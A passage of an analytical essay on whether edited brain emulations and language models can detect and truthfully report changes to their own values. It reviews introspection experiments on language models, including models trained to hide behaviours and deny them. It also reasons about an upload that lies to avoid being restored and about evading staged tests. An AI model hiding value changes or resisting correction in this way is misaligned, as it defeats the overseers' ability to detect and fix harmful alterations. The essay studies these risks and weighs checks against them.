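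On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for harmful behaviour and 0.62 for self-rated harmfulness. After retraining, these averages fell to 0.43 and 0.14. Across 15 versions of the models, behaviour and self-rating correlated at .79.

After retraining, the models correctly rated themselves as less harmful, but their self-ratings improved more than their behaviour did. This was mainly true of the two smaller models, which rated themselves as mostly harmless but were still fairly harmful. The self-ratings and behaviour scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each provocative question.

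The correlation could also arise without self-knowledge. A model trained to give bad answers may call itself evil because it now gives that sort of answer to most questions, including questions about itself. Each version also rated only its present self, and the researchers then compared the versions, as Pham and colleagues compared patients' questionnaires from before and after surgery.

Other altered models have described themselves much less accurately. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to have particular habits, such as always choosing the cheapest home. When simply asked about unusual behaviour, the models described the habit correctly less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. Some of these habits appeared only in response to a trigger, which may make them harder to report than a general tendency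 to take risks.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, altered a model's activity instead of its weights. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activity when it was about to discuss bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he could insert "thoughts" into its activity, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

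Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, noticed the inserted concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials when it was inserted at the best strength and place. An answer counted only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the concept from its own words. The publicly released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing inserted.

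A model's claim to have detected something was therefore good evidence of an insertion, but the absence of such a claim was only weak evidence that nothing had been inserted. If the chance of an insertion is 50% beforehand, it falls only to about 44% when the model does not notice and name a concept.

The model's answers also depended on how the question was asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the model said yes 20% of the time with nothing inserted and 42% of the time with a concept inserted. Only 2 of the 50 answers given after an insertion suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

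*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. The table gives each model's highest average rates at any depth in its network.

| Study | Model | Noticed something | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | not given | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
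| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The last column shows no false alarms in 30 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The two models often detected that a concept had been inserted but could not identify it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had inserted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people invent plausible causes for their own judgements.

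Their control questions show that even a correct "yes" can be misleading. At many depths, an insertion made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At a depth where Qwen did distinguish the two, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often about its own inserted thoughts, so it did detect some of them, but an insertion also made it more willing to agree to strange suggestions.

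A model can also detect an inserted concept internally but deny it when asked. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers inserted a concept while a model processed an earlier part of the conversation. When asked later, the model denied the insertion, although intermediate stages of its processing contained clear signs of detection. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised the share of insertions it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald found similar internal signs in trials where their models had answered no.

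In these tests the models recognised a disturbance, which is more than describing a disposition, but they had not acquired a new value or opinion. The nearest human case may be a participant in De Haan and colleagues' study, who noticed her increased sexual desire because it felt foreign but at first took her new short temper for her own. An edit that changed a model's dispositions throughout might likewise go unnoticed because nothing would stand out.

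### False records of a model's choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment for fifteen models. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot answers, chose the better one in each pair and explained why. Wu then calmly replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked why that answer was stronger.

Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Wu also gave a version of the task to 50 people, who noticed only 9% of the swaps. But the people saw only the swapped answer, while the models still had the whole conversation, including their real choice and their reasons for it.

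Wu then had the models state their choices without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false accounts, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted significantly more, though six still caught nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models detect a false account by matching it against their earlier text rather than by monitoring themselves.

However, DeepSeek-R1's choice was still on record as a single letter, so it had enough information to object. It may have gone along with the user, as Moore and Haggard suspected polite participants of doing. This is plausible because when Wu, in another test, described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

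In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) selected trivial preferences that a model expressed consistently when they reworded the question, such as favouring small independent video games over blockbusters. They then inserted text into the record of the conversation in which the model appeared to favour the other option, and asked the model whether all the words attributed to it were its own.

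Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the researchers put them, and never denied writing text that was its own. With more helpful questioning, it recognised 95% of one kind of insertion. This resembles the French experiment with photographs, in which a guided interview revealed much that the usual question had not.

Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. It could have considered the games again and reached the same answer, so this does not show that it remembered what it had preferred.

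Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models do sometimes draw on their earlier state. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in a model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually answered no. When he inserted the concept of bread into Opus 4.1's internal activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Inserting the concept after the word had no such effect.

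The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activity before it "spoke". That earlier activity is the closest thing in these experiments to a private memory of a past state, and Lindsey was able to falsify it. But none of the three studies changed a lasting preference, so they test whether a model detects a false record, as the Lund experiments did with people, and not whether it recognises that it has changed.

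### Can a model report what has changed?

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, each to mention a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They then asked each model, without the code, what topic it had been trained to mention. The answers averaged 1.21 on a five-point scale of closeness to the truth.

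The researchers also trained an add-on, a small extra set of weights, using 4,660 altered models whose topics they knew. With the add-on attached, 100 other models scored 4.76. But an add-on trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories a model had learned, and vice versa.

These answers describe a change, but the altered models probably did not recognise one. All of them were variants of the same original, so the add-on could learn during training how an altered model differs from that original. The add-on works more like a measuring instrument that reports this difference in words.

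Shenoy and colleagues trained a similar add-on on a wider range of behaviours and tested whether it revealed only changes. When they gave a model a hidden behaviour after training the add-on, the add-on made the model describe that behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers. When the original model already had the behaviour, the rate was 8% to 10%. The add-on was better at revealing changes, but it also revealed existing behaviours, so a correct description does not prove that the behaviour is new.

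None of these studies measured the perceived share of change. To measure it, researchers would record a model's ratings on some value questions, fine-tune it towards different ratings, and then ask it for its current and original ratings. They would ask the same questions of a copy fine-tuned on something irrelevant. They would also need to choose values on which the original model differed from most AI models. Otherwise, a model could give its old ratings correctly by guessing what a typical assistant would say.

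### How far does the comparison with a brain go?

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can describe themselves convincingly without examining anything. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would do things such as misuse a tool or give in to pushback. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did (r = .04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to .24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated just as well with the models' behavior (.28).

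Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting.

A model may also have no record of its earlier state. Fine-tuning overwrites the old weights, and a model normally has no access to past conversations unless someone supplies the text. Its only information about its earlier state comes from its training text or from what remains of its old dispositions. People reconstruct their past opinions badly, but they can remember events, such as having campaigned for a candidate. A model's failure to report a change therefore may not show whether a system with such memories would also fail.

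Training can also change what a model says about itself without changing the disposition it describes. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detect inserted concepts best in the assistant role that later training gives them. Lindsey had also found that models without the later training did no better than chance, but he co-wrote this paper, so it does not independently confirm his work. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), fine-tuning a model to detect inserted concepts raised its accuracy to 85%, with no false alarms.

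Training can also teach a model to deny an alteration. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on AuditBench, a set of 56 models whose makers gave them troubling behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and then trained them not to confess. Two that Shenoy's team examined closely never admitted their behaviour when asked directly. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once, so the training not to confess had not removed the information from their weights.

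## Could an edited upload be trusted when it says its values are unchanged?

A language model usually has no memory of what it was like before someone altered it. An upload would have a person's memories, so it could at least try to compare its present values with its old ones. Koene (2006), who works on brain emulation, asked whether a person whose brain functions had all moved into artificial replacements could tell us that their personal identity had survived. The question about an edited upload is narrower, because it concerns only values. Nobody can yet ask an upload, so we can only infer an answer from what people, patients and language models do.

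### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. To report that its values have not changed, an upload compares its present values with the past values it remembers.
2. It partly rebuilds its memory of those past values from its present ones.
3. The edit has altered its present values.
4. It will therefore remember past values that resemble its new ones, and will often report no change, just as it would if the edit had left its values alone.

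The third step is a supposition, not a claim that every edit changes values. The sceptic argues that if the upload would say "my values are unchanged" whether or not they had changed, hearing it say so doesn't help anyone tell whether they have.

The more the upload's memory of its old values is shaped by its present ones, the more changes it would miss. The students who read about spanking perceived about a quarter of their change, as if their present view counted three times as much as their old one in what they remembered. Suppose an upload's memory works the same way, and that it reports a change only when it perceives a difference of at least one point on a nine-point scale. A value would then have to move by four points, say from 2 to 6, before the upload mentioned it. If past and present counted equally in its memory, two points would be enough.

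An upload might report that its values are unchanged without comparing them with what it remembers of its earlier values. If its developers had said that the edit would affect only its working memory, it might simply infer that its values were the same, and its report would repeat what the developers believed. An upload might also notice a change without a comparison, because a new desire felt foreign, as it did to one of the patients with deep brain stimulation. So the first step is false of some reports, but only the foreign feeling makes the upload's reports more reliable.

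The evidence that people rebuild their past attitudes is good, though much of it concerns opinions they held loosely. Someone who has acted on a value for decades remembers many events that involved it, and people remember events fairly well. Most Democrats in the 2016 study, for example, remembered whether they had backed Clinton. An upload that remembers turning down a job to keep a promise has evidence about its old values that doesn't depend on how it feels about promises today. But it still has to interpret the memory, and if it no longer cares about promises, it may decide that it turned the job down because it never wanted it.

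Whether an edit would change an upload's values depends on the edit. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines researchers altering emulations to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and some to make it more productive. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, expects less scope for redesign because he thinks brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise one "beyond a limited set of tweaks".

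Small edits may be less safe than they sound. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that the values of a large mind separate easily from its other parts. If he is right, an edit meant only to speed up learning could also change what the upload cares about. Deep brain stimulation offers some reassurance, since it seldom seems to cause lasting changes in personality, but it targets one small region, while an edit could reach the whole brain.

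If edits rarely changed values, most uploads that said their values were unchanged would be right. But as with the patients, they would be right mainly because change was rare.

### Records, warnings and sudden changes

An upload might not need to rely on memory. Hanson expects emulations to keep audio-visual recordings of their lives and to be able to afford an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of experienced time. Koene suggests that even a written journal may count as memory stored outside the body. With records like these, an upload could look up what it used to say and do.

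This is a good reply to the second step of the sceptic's argument, but it doesn't restore much trust in testimony. Once exact records exist, anybody can compare them with the upload's present answers, and the upload's own verdict adds little. The upload would read its old answers with its present values, so it might misjudge what it meant by them. Suppose it wrote before the edit that honesty mattered greatly to it, and it still agrees with every word. If the edit has made it think that misleading someone with true statements is honest, the two answers will match although the value has changed. Recordings of what it did when the truth was awkward would be better evidence than its written principles.

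An upload would also usually know that someone had edited it. This should help when a change goes unnoticed only because nobody has thought to compare the upload's values before and after. Adrian hadn't noticed how different he was after doctors switched on his stimulation, but he agreed that he had changed as soon as someone asked him. Knowing about the edit will help less when the upload misremembers its earlier values, since people kept missing false feedback about their choices even after researchers told them to look for it.

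A warning can also make an upload more likely to say it has changed without making it any better at telling whether it has. Suppose that without a warning it misses 80% of real changes and wrongly reports a change 10% of the time, while with a warning it misses only 40% but wrongly reports a change 55% of the time. The warned upload catches three times as many real changes, but its denials are no stronger as evidence, because in both cases a report of "no change" multiplies the odds of a change by about 0.89 (0.8 / 0.9 without the warning and 0.4 / 0.45 with it).

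People can miss even a sudden change in their attitudes, as the students did when a classmate turned them against busing in a single discussion. It is still reasonable to expect people to notice a sudden change more easily than a slow one, as Patient 07 did with her stimulation and her drugs.

An edit could be more sudden than any of these. If the developers paused the upload, altered it and restarted it, it would experience no transition. If its memories were intact, it might immediately notice a contrast with the moment before the pause. But it would have to look for that contrast, whereas patients awake during stimulation can feel their mood lift. Developers could also edit the upload while it was running, one brain region at a time, which might make the change as hard to notice as the slow effects of a drug. No evidence shows which kind of edit would be easier to detect.

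### Four things an edit might change

Whether an edited upload's report can be trusted depends a lot on what the edit changes besides its values. Suppose a woman has always taken promises very seriously, and developers edit her upload and then ask it whether its values have changed. The answers in this table are predictions based on evidence from humans.

| What the edit changes | What the upload probably says | What could expose the error |
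|---|---|---|
| Values only | "No", perhaps with some hesitation | Questions about particular past decisions |
| Values and memories | "No", with memories to support it | Records kept outside the upload |
| Values and self-assessment | "No, I care about promises as much as ever" | Its behaviour |
| Records only | "Yes, apparently", or it defends the false record | An untouched set of records |

If the edit changes only the upload's values and leaves its memories intact, it may care little about promises but still remember driving through the night to keep one. If asked about promises in general, it may well say that it has always been relaxed about them. If asked why it made that drive, it might realise that it would not do so now, or it might attribute the drive to youth or guilt. Petitmengin and colleagues found that a guided interview helped people recall choices they otherwise misreported,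 so patient questioning is most likely to reveal the edit when the memories are intact.

An edit that also altered her memories would leave nothing inside the upload for an interviewer to draw out. It might remember staying at home that night. An edit could also alter memories unintentionally. Linssen and Koene point out that neuroscientists think the connections between neurons store memories, so errors in reconstructing those connections could erase or distort memories. An edit that rewired connections for some other purpose could presumably do the same, but it would be unlikely to alter every relevant memory in a consistent direction unless somebody designed it to. Accidental changes would more probably leave gaps and contradictions, which would be a warning.

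The third case is worse in one respect, because neither accurate records nor a questionnaire about the upload's present values would reveal the change. The upload correctly remembers how much promises mattered to her and understands that the question is whether they still do, but it misjudges its present values. Patients with frontotemporal dementia can make a similar mistake when they describe themselves as considerate after they have stopped being so. The upload would agree with the records, and it would describe its present values wrongly on the questionnaire. It might say that promises are sacred and break one soon afterwards.

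If somebody has altered only the records, her values are the same and the upload's first answer, "no", is correct. But if it then reads a false statement that she used to think promises unimportant, it may conclude that its memory is wrong and report a change that never happened. Or it may accept the statement as its present view and defend it, as people in the Lund experiments did with answers they had not given. Altering the records could then shift the upload's actual values toward the false ones.

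Real edits might not fit any one of these cases. If Hanson is right that values are hard to separate from the rest of a mind, an edit that changed only values would be difficult to make, even on purpose.

### How much is a denial worth?

Bem and McConnell's essay writers give some idea of how little a listener can learn from a person's denial that they have changed. Five of them reported a change incorrectly, and the published counts do not show how many of those five had actually changed.

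If all five had, an unchanged student was 1.38 times as likely as a changed one to say "no change". If none had, the figure was 0.66. A listener can apply this to an upload by converting their estimate of the chance that its values are unchanged to odds, then multiplying those odds by one of these figures.

| Chance that values are unchanged, before asking | After "no change", using 1.38 | After "no change", using 0.66 |
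|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 86% |
| 50% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 13% | 7% |

The answer hardly changes the estimate, and it isn't clear whether it should raise or lower it. The figure would be 1.07 if two of the five students had not changed, and 0.93 if three had not.

These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast for uploads. They come from a small group of students who had written an essay, which is very different from having one's brain altered. An upload might do better than the students, because nobody had warned them that their attitudes might change and they had no records to consult. It might also do worse, because an edit, unlike writing an essay, could damage its memory or its ability to assess itself.

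The calculation is more useful for showing how reliably an upload would have to detect changes in its own values. To raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 95%, an unchanged upload would have to be 19 times as likely as a changed one to report no change. If an unchanged upload wrongly reported a change 10% of the time, a changed one could miss no more than about one change in 21, whereas the students missed roughly three or four in every five.

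### Keeping only the edits that the upload approves

Developers might try an edit on a copy of the upload, ask the copy whether its values were intact, and discard the edit if it said they weren't. Shulman describes a similar cycle for productivity, in which experimenters try different methods on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. He doesn't propose using the copy's approval as the test, so the argument below is an inference from the evidence on missed changes, not his view.

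If developers kept only the edits after which the upload said its values were unchanged, they would remove the changes it noticed and keep the ones it missed. Imagine 100 edits that all change the upload's values. Half leave its self-assessment intact, and it notices 80% of those. The other half also impair its self-assessment, and it notices only 10% of those. The developers keep the 55 edits it missed, and 45 of them impair self-assessment, so the share of such edits rises from half to 82%.

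The filter is still useful, because it removed 45 harmful edits. But the upload's approval shouldn't be counted again as evidence that the surviving edits are safe, because every surviving edit has that approval, including the 55 that changed the upload's values.

Repeating the process makes this worse. If an earlier edit has weakened the upload's ability to assess itself, it will judge the next edit less well. Each version also compares itself with the version just before it, so a series of small changes can pass when one large change would not. Ten edits that each moved a value half a point in the same direction would move it five points on a nine-point scale, though no single edit would be easy to notice. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Koene named controlling cumulative errors as a challenge in building emulations. Successive edits would need similar control, most simply by comparing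 every version with the original.

Approval has another weakness as a test, because an upload can notice a change and like it. It judges the edit with the values that the edit gave it. If an edit made it care less about consent, it might not mind that nobody had asked for its consent.

Selection of this kind would happen even in a careful laboratory that wanted to preserve the upload's values. Writers on emulation have mostly worried about competition. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) suggested that fast and cheap copying could once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. Shulman adds that competition could force people to widely adopt any alterations that raised productivity at the risk of insanity or changed values. He also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an emulation with objectionable values might repeatedly enhance its own intelligence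 and impose those values on the future. Bostrom also warned that unrestrained competition among emulations might largely eliminate things people value, such as happiness and humour.

Shulman suggests limiting change by replacing each working copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would stop copies from drifting apart as they had different experiences. But if an edit had changed a value in the saved state and nobody had noticed, every fresh copy would have the changed value too.

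### An upload that hides a change

An upload might also lie about its values. Suppose an edit makes it more ambitious, and it notices. If it tells the developers, they will probably restore the earlier version. That would be a loss by its new values, so it has a reason to say that nothing has changed. This reason gets stronger the more the developers rely on its word.

Linssen and Koene note that people taking tests may try to look better or worse than they are, and that designers can build in checks for inconsistent or exaggerated answers. These checks should catch clumsy lies, but they would be less effective against an upload that remembered its old answers and repeated them.

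Shulman proposes a wider range of checks: exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of the copies' software. These are meant to reveal a copy's current loyalties, so they don't depend on its account of whether it has changed. *Shulman On Superorgs* warns that detecting and removing differences in values might be quite expensive in general. It adds that people are already well adapted to working in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

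A staged situation can test an upload's values only if the upload behaves as it would in a real one. Hanson imagines emulations agreeing to spend some time in simulations they cannot distinguish from reality. He expects them to suspect a simulation whenever their situation is unusual, and to be especially loyal then. This would suit an employer who wants good behaviour in emergencies, but it would make values harder to measure, because an upload that hides its ambitions would also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Ordinary situations, in which nothing seems to be at stake, might reveal more.

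Copying gives the tester some advantages that no psychologist has with a human subject. A tester could run the same scene many times from one saved state, with small variations, without the upload remembering earlier runs. Hanson also expects archived copies to help courts establish what someone knew and intended. A tester could likewise restore a copy from just before a suspicious answer and ask the question again in a situation where the upload would lose nothing by telling the truth.

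The developers could also give an upload less reason to lie by letting it know that, if it reported a change, they would store its present version safely instead of deleting it. This wouldn't satisfy an upload that wanted to act on its new values, but it might satisfy one that mainly wanted to survive.

### Asking about the present

The sceptical argument applies when an upload says its values haven't changed, because it must remember its old values to make that claim. Developers can avoid relying on its memory by asking about its current values before and after the edit, then comparing the answers themselves. Psychologists did the same when they compared patients' questionnaires from before and after brain surgery. Linssen and Koene recommend a similar comparison, using a profile of scores across many tests, to judge whether an emulation is faithful to the original person, though they regard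 even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

The questions would have to be specific, because an upload would probably give the same answer to "How much do you value honesty?" before and after almost any edit. A better question would describe a situation in which honesty conflicts with loyalty or money and ask what the upload would do. Developers could then compare its answer with what it does in a similar situation. They should ask for its present answers before showing it the answers it gave before the edit.

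An upload with a good memory might still repeat what it said last time, honestly or not. To prevent this, the developers could have a copy answer some of the questions before the edit, without showing those questions to the upload they plan to edit.

Some answers will differ even if the edit did nothing. Koene makes a related point about groups of neurons, whose responses vary from one occasion to another. He proposes that a change in the details does not matter if the group's behaviour stays within its normal range. Applying this to values would mean first measuring how much the upload's answers vary without an edit. If it normally changes its answers to two dilemmas out of forty, a change on three after an edit means little, but a change on fifteen would be a reason to stop. But even if the total stayed within the normal range, a single changed answer could matter a great deal if the question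 was whether to harm someone.

This method works best for edits that change only values, or values and memories, because the old answers are stored outside the upload. It would not reliably detect an edit that damaged the upload's ability to assess itself, because the upload would sincerely describe values it no longer acted on. In that case, the developers would have to rely on the upload's behaviour, comparison with an unedited copy, or, if anyone learns how, reading values directly from the simulated brain.

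Asking the upload directly whether it has changed would still be worthwhile, mainly in case it says yes. It might mention a change that no questionnaire covered, such as finding old friends dull. The report could be a false alarm, but it would give the developers a place to look, and checking it would be a small burden compared with the harm of missing a real change.

### Sham edits and known edits

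Developers could measure how reliable an upload's denials are by using sham edits and known edits. A sham edit would put the upload through the whole procedure of pausing, processing and restarting without changing anything, so any change it reported afterwards would be a false alarm. A known edit would alter a value by an amount that the developers had already confirmed from behaviour, and a report of no change would be a miss. Neither the upload nor its questioner should know which kind of edit it had received. Researchers already test language models in this way by inserting a concept on some trials and nothing on others.

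None of the emulation authors describes this procedure, though Linssen and Koene come close. They suggest checking tests against easily produced variants of an emulation that run with different technical settings. Developers could use the same capability to make many copies from one saved state, give each a different sham or known edit, and question them all.

If an upload reported all of 60 known edits, its true miss rate would probably be below 5%. Suppose its false-alarm rate was 10% and there was a 90% chance that some new edit had left its values unchanged. A report of "no change" would then raise that chance to more than 99%. But the 60 edited copies would share the same blind spots, unlike 60 different people. If they all received the same edit, they might all give the same answer, so the developers would have to vary which values they altered and by how much. By making some edits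 very small, they could also find the size of change that the upload noticed half the time.

The main difficulty is that good results on known edits might not carry over to the edit that matters. Developers would practise on small, well-understood changes, but the edit they worried about might be large and might damage the abilities they had measured. They could check for some of this damage by giving further sham and known edits to copies of the edited upload. If the original had noticed 95% of known edits and the edited version noticed 40%, its reports would deserve much less trust. But an upload that passed could still fail to notice the earlier edit, just as someone may notice today's bad mood without realising that she has become more irritable over ten years.

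The copy would also have to have the same incentives as the upload. A copy that expects the developers to delete it whatever it says has no reason to lie, so its honesty is little evidence that an upload would be honest when it could keep its new values by lying. If the conditions do match, the procedure measures what a listener needs to know, because it counts both lies and honest mistakes as misses.

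The developers would also have to recognise a change in values from behaviour before they could call any edit a known one. This limits the method to values they can already test in some other way. Testimony would be an easier check on those values, and perhaps a guide to similar ones, but the developers would have no independent measure of how well the upload reported on values that nobody knew how to test.

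Each known edit would deliberately change the values of a copy that may be a person, and each sham edit would mislead such a copy. The original upload could consent to all this, including the later deletion of the copies, before the developers copied it. But a copy whose values had changed might no longer agree, and the developers would have to decide whether the earlier consent still bound it.
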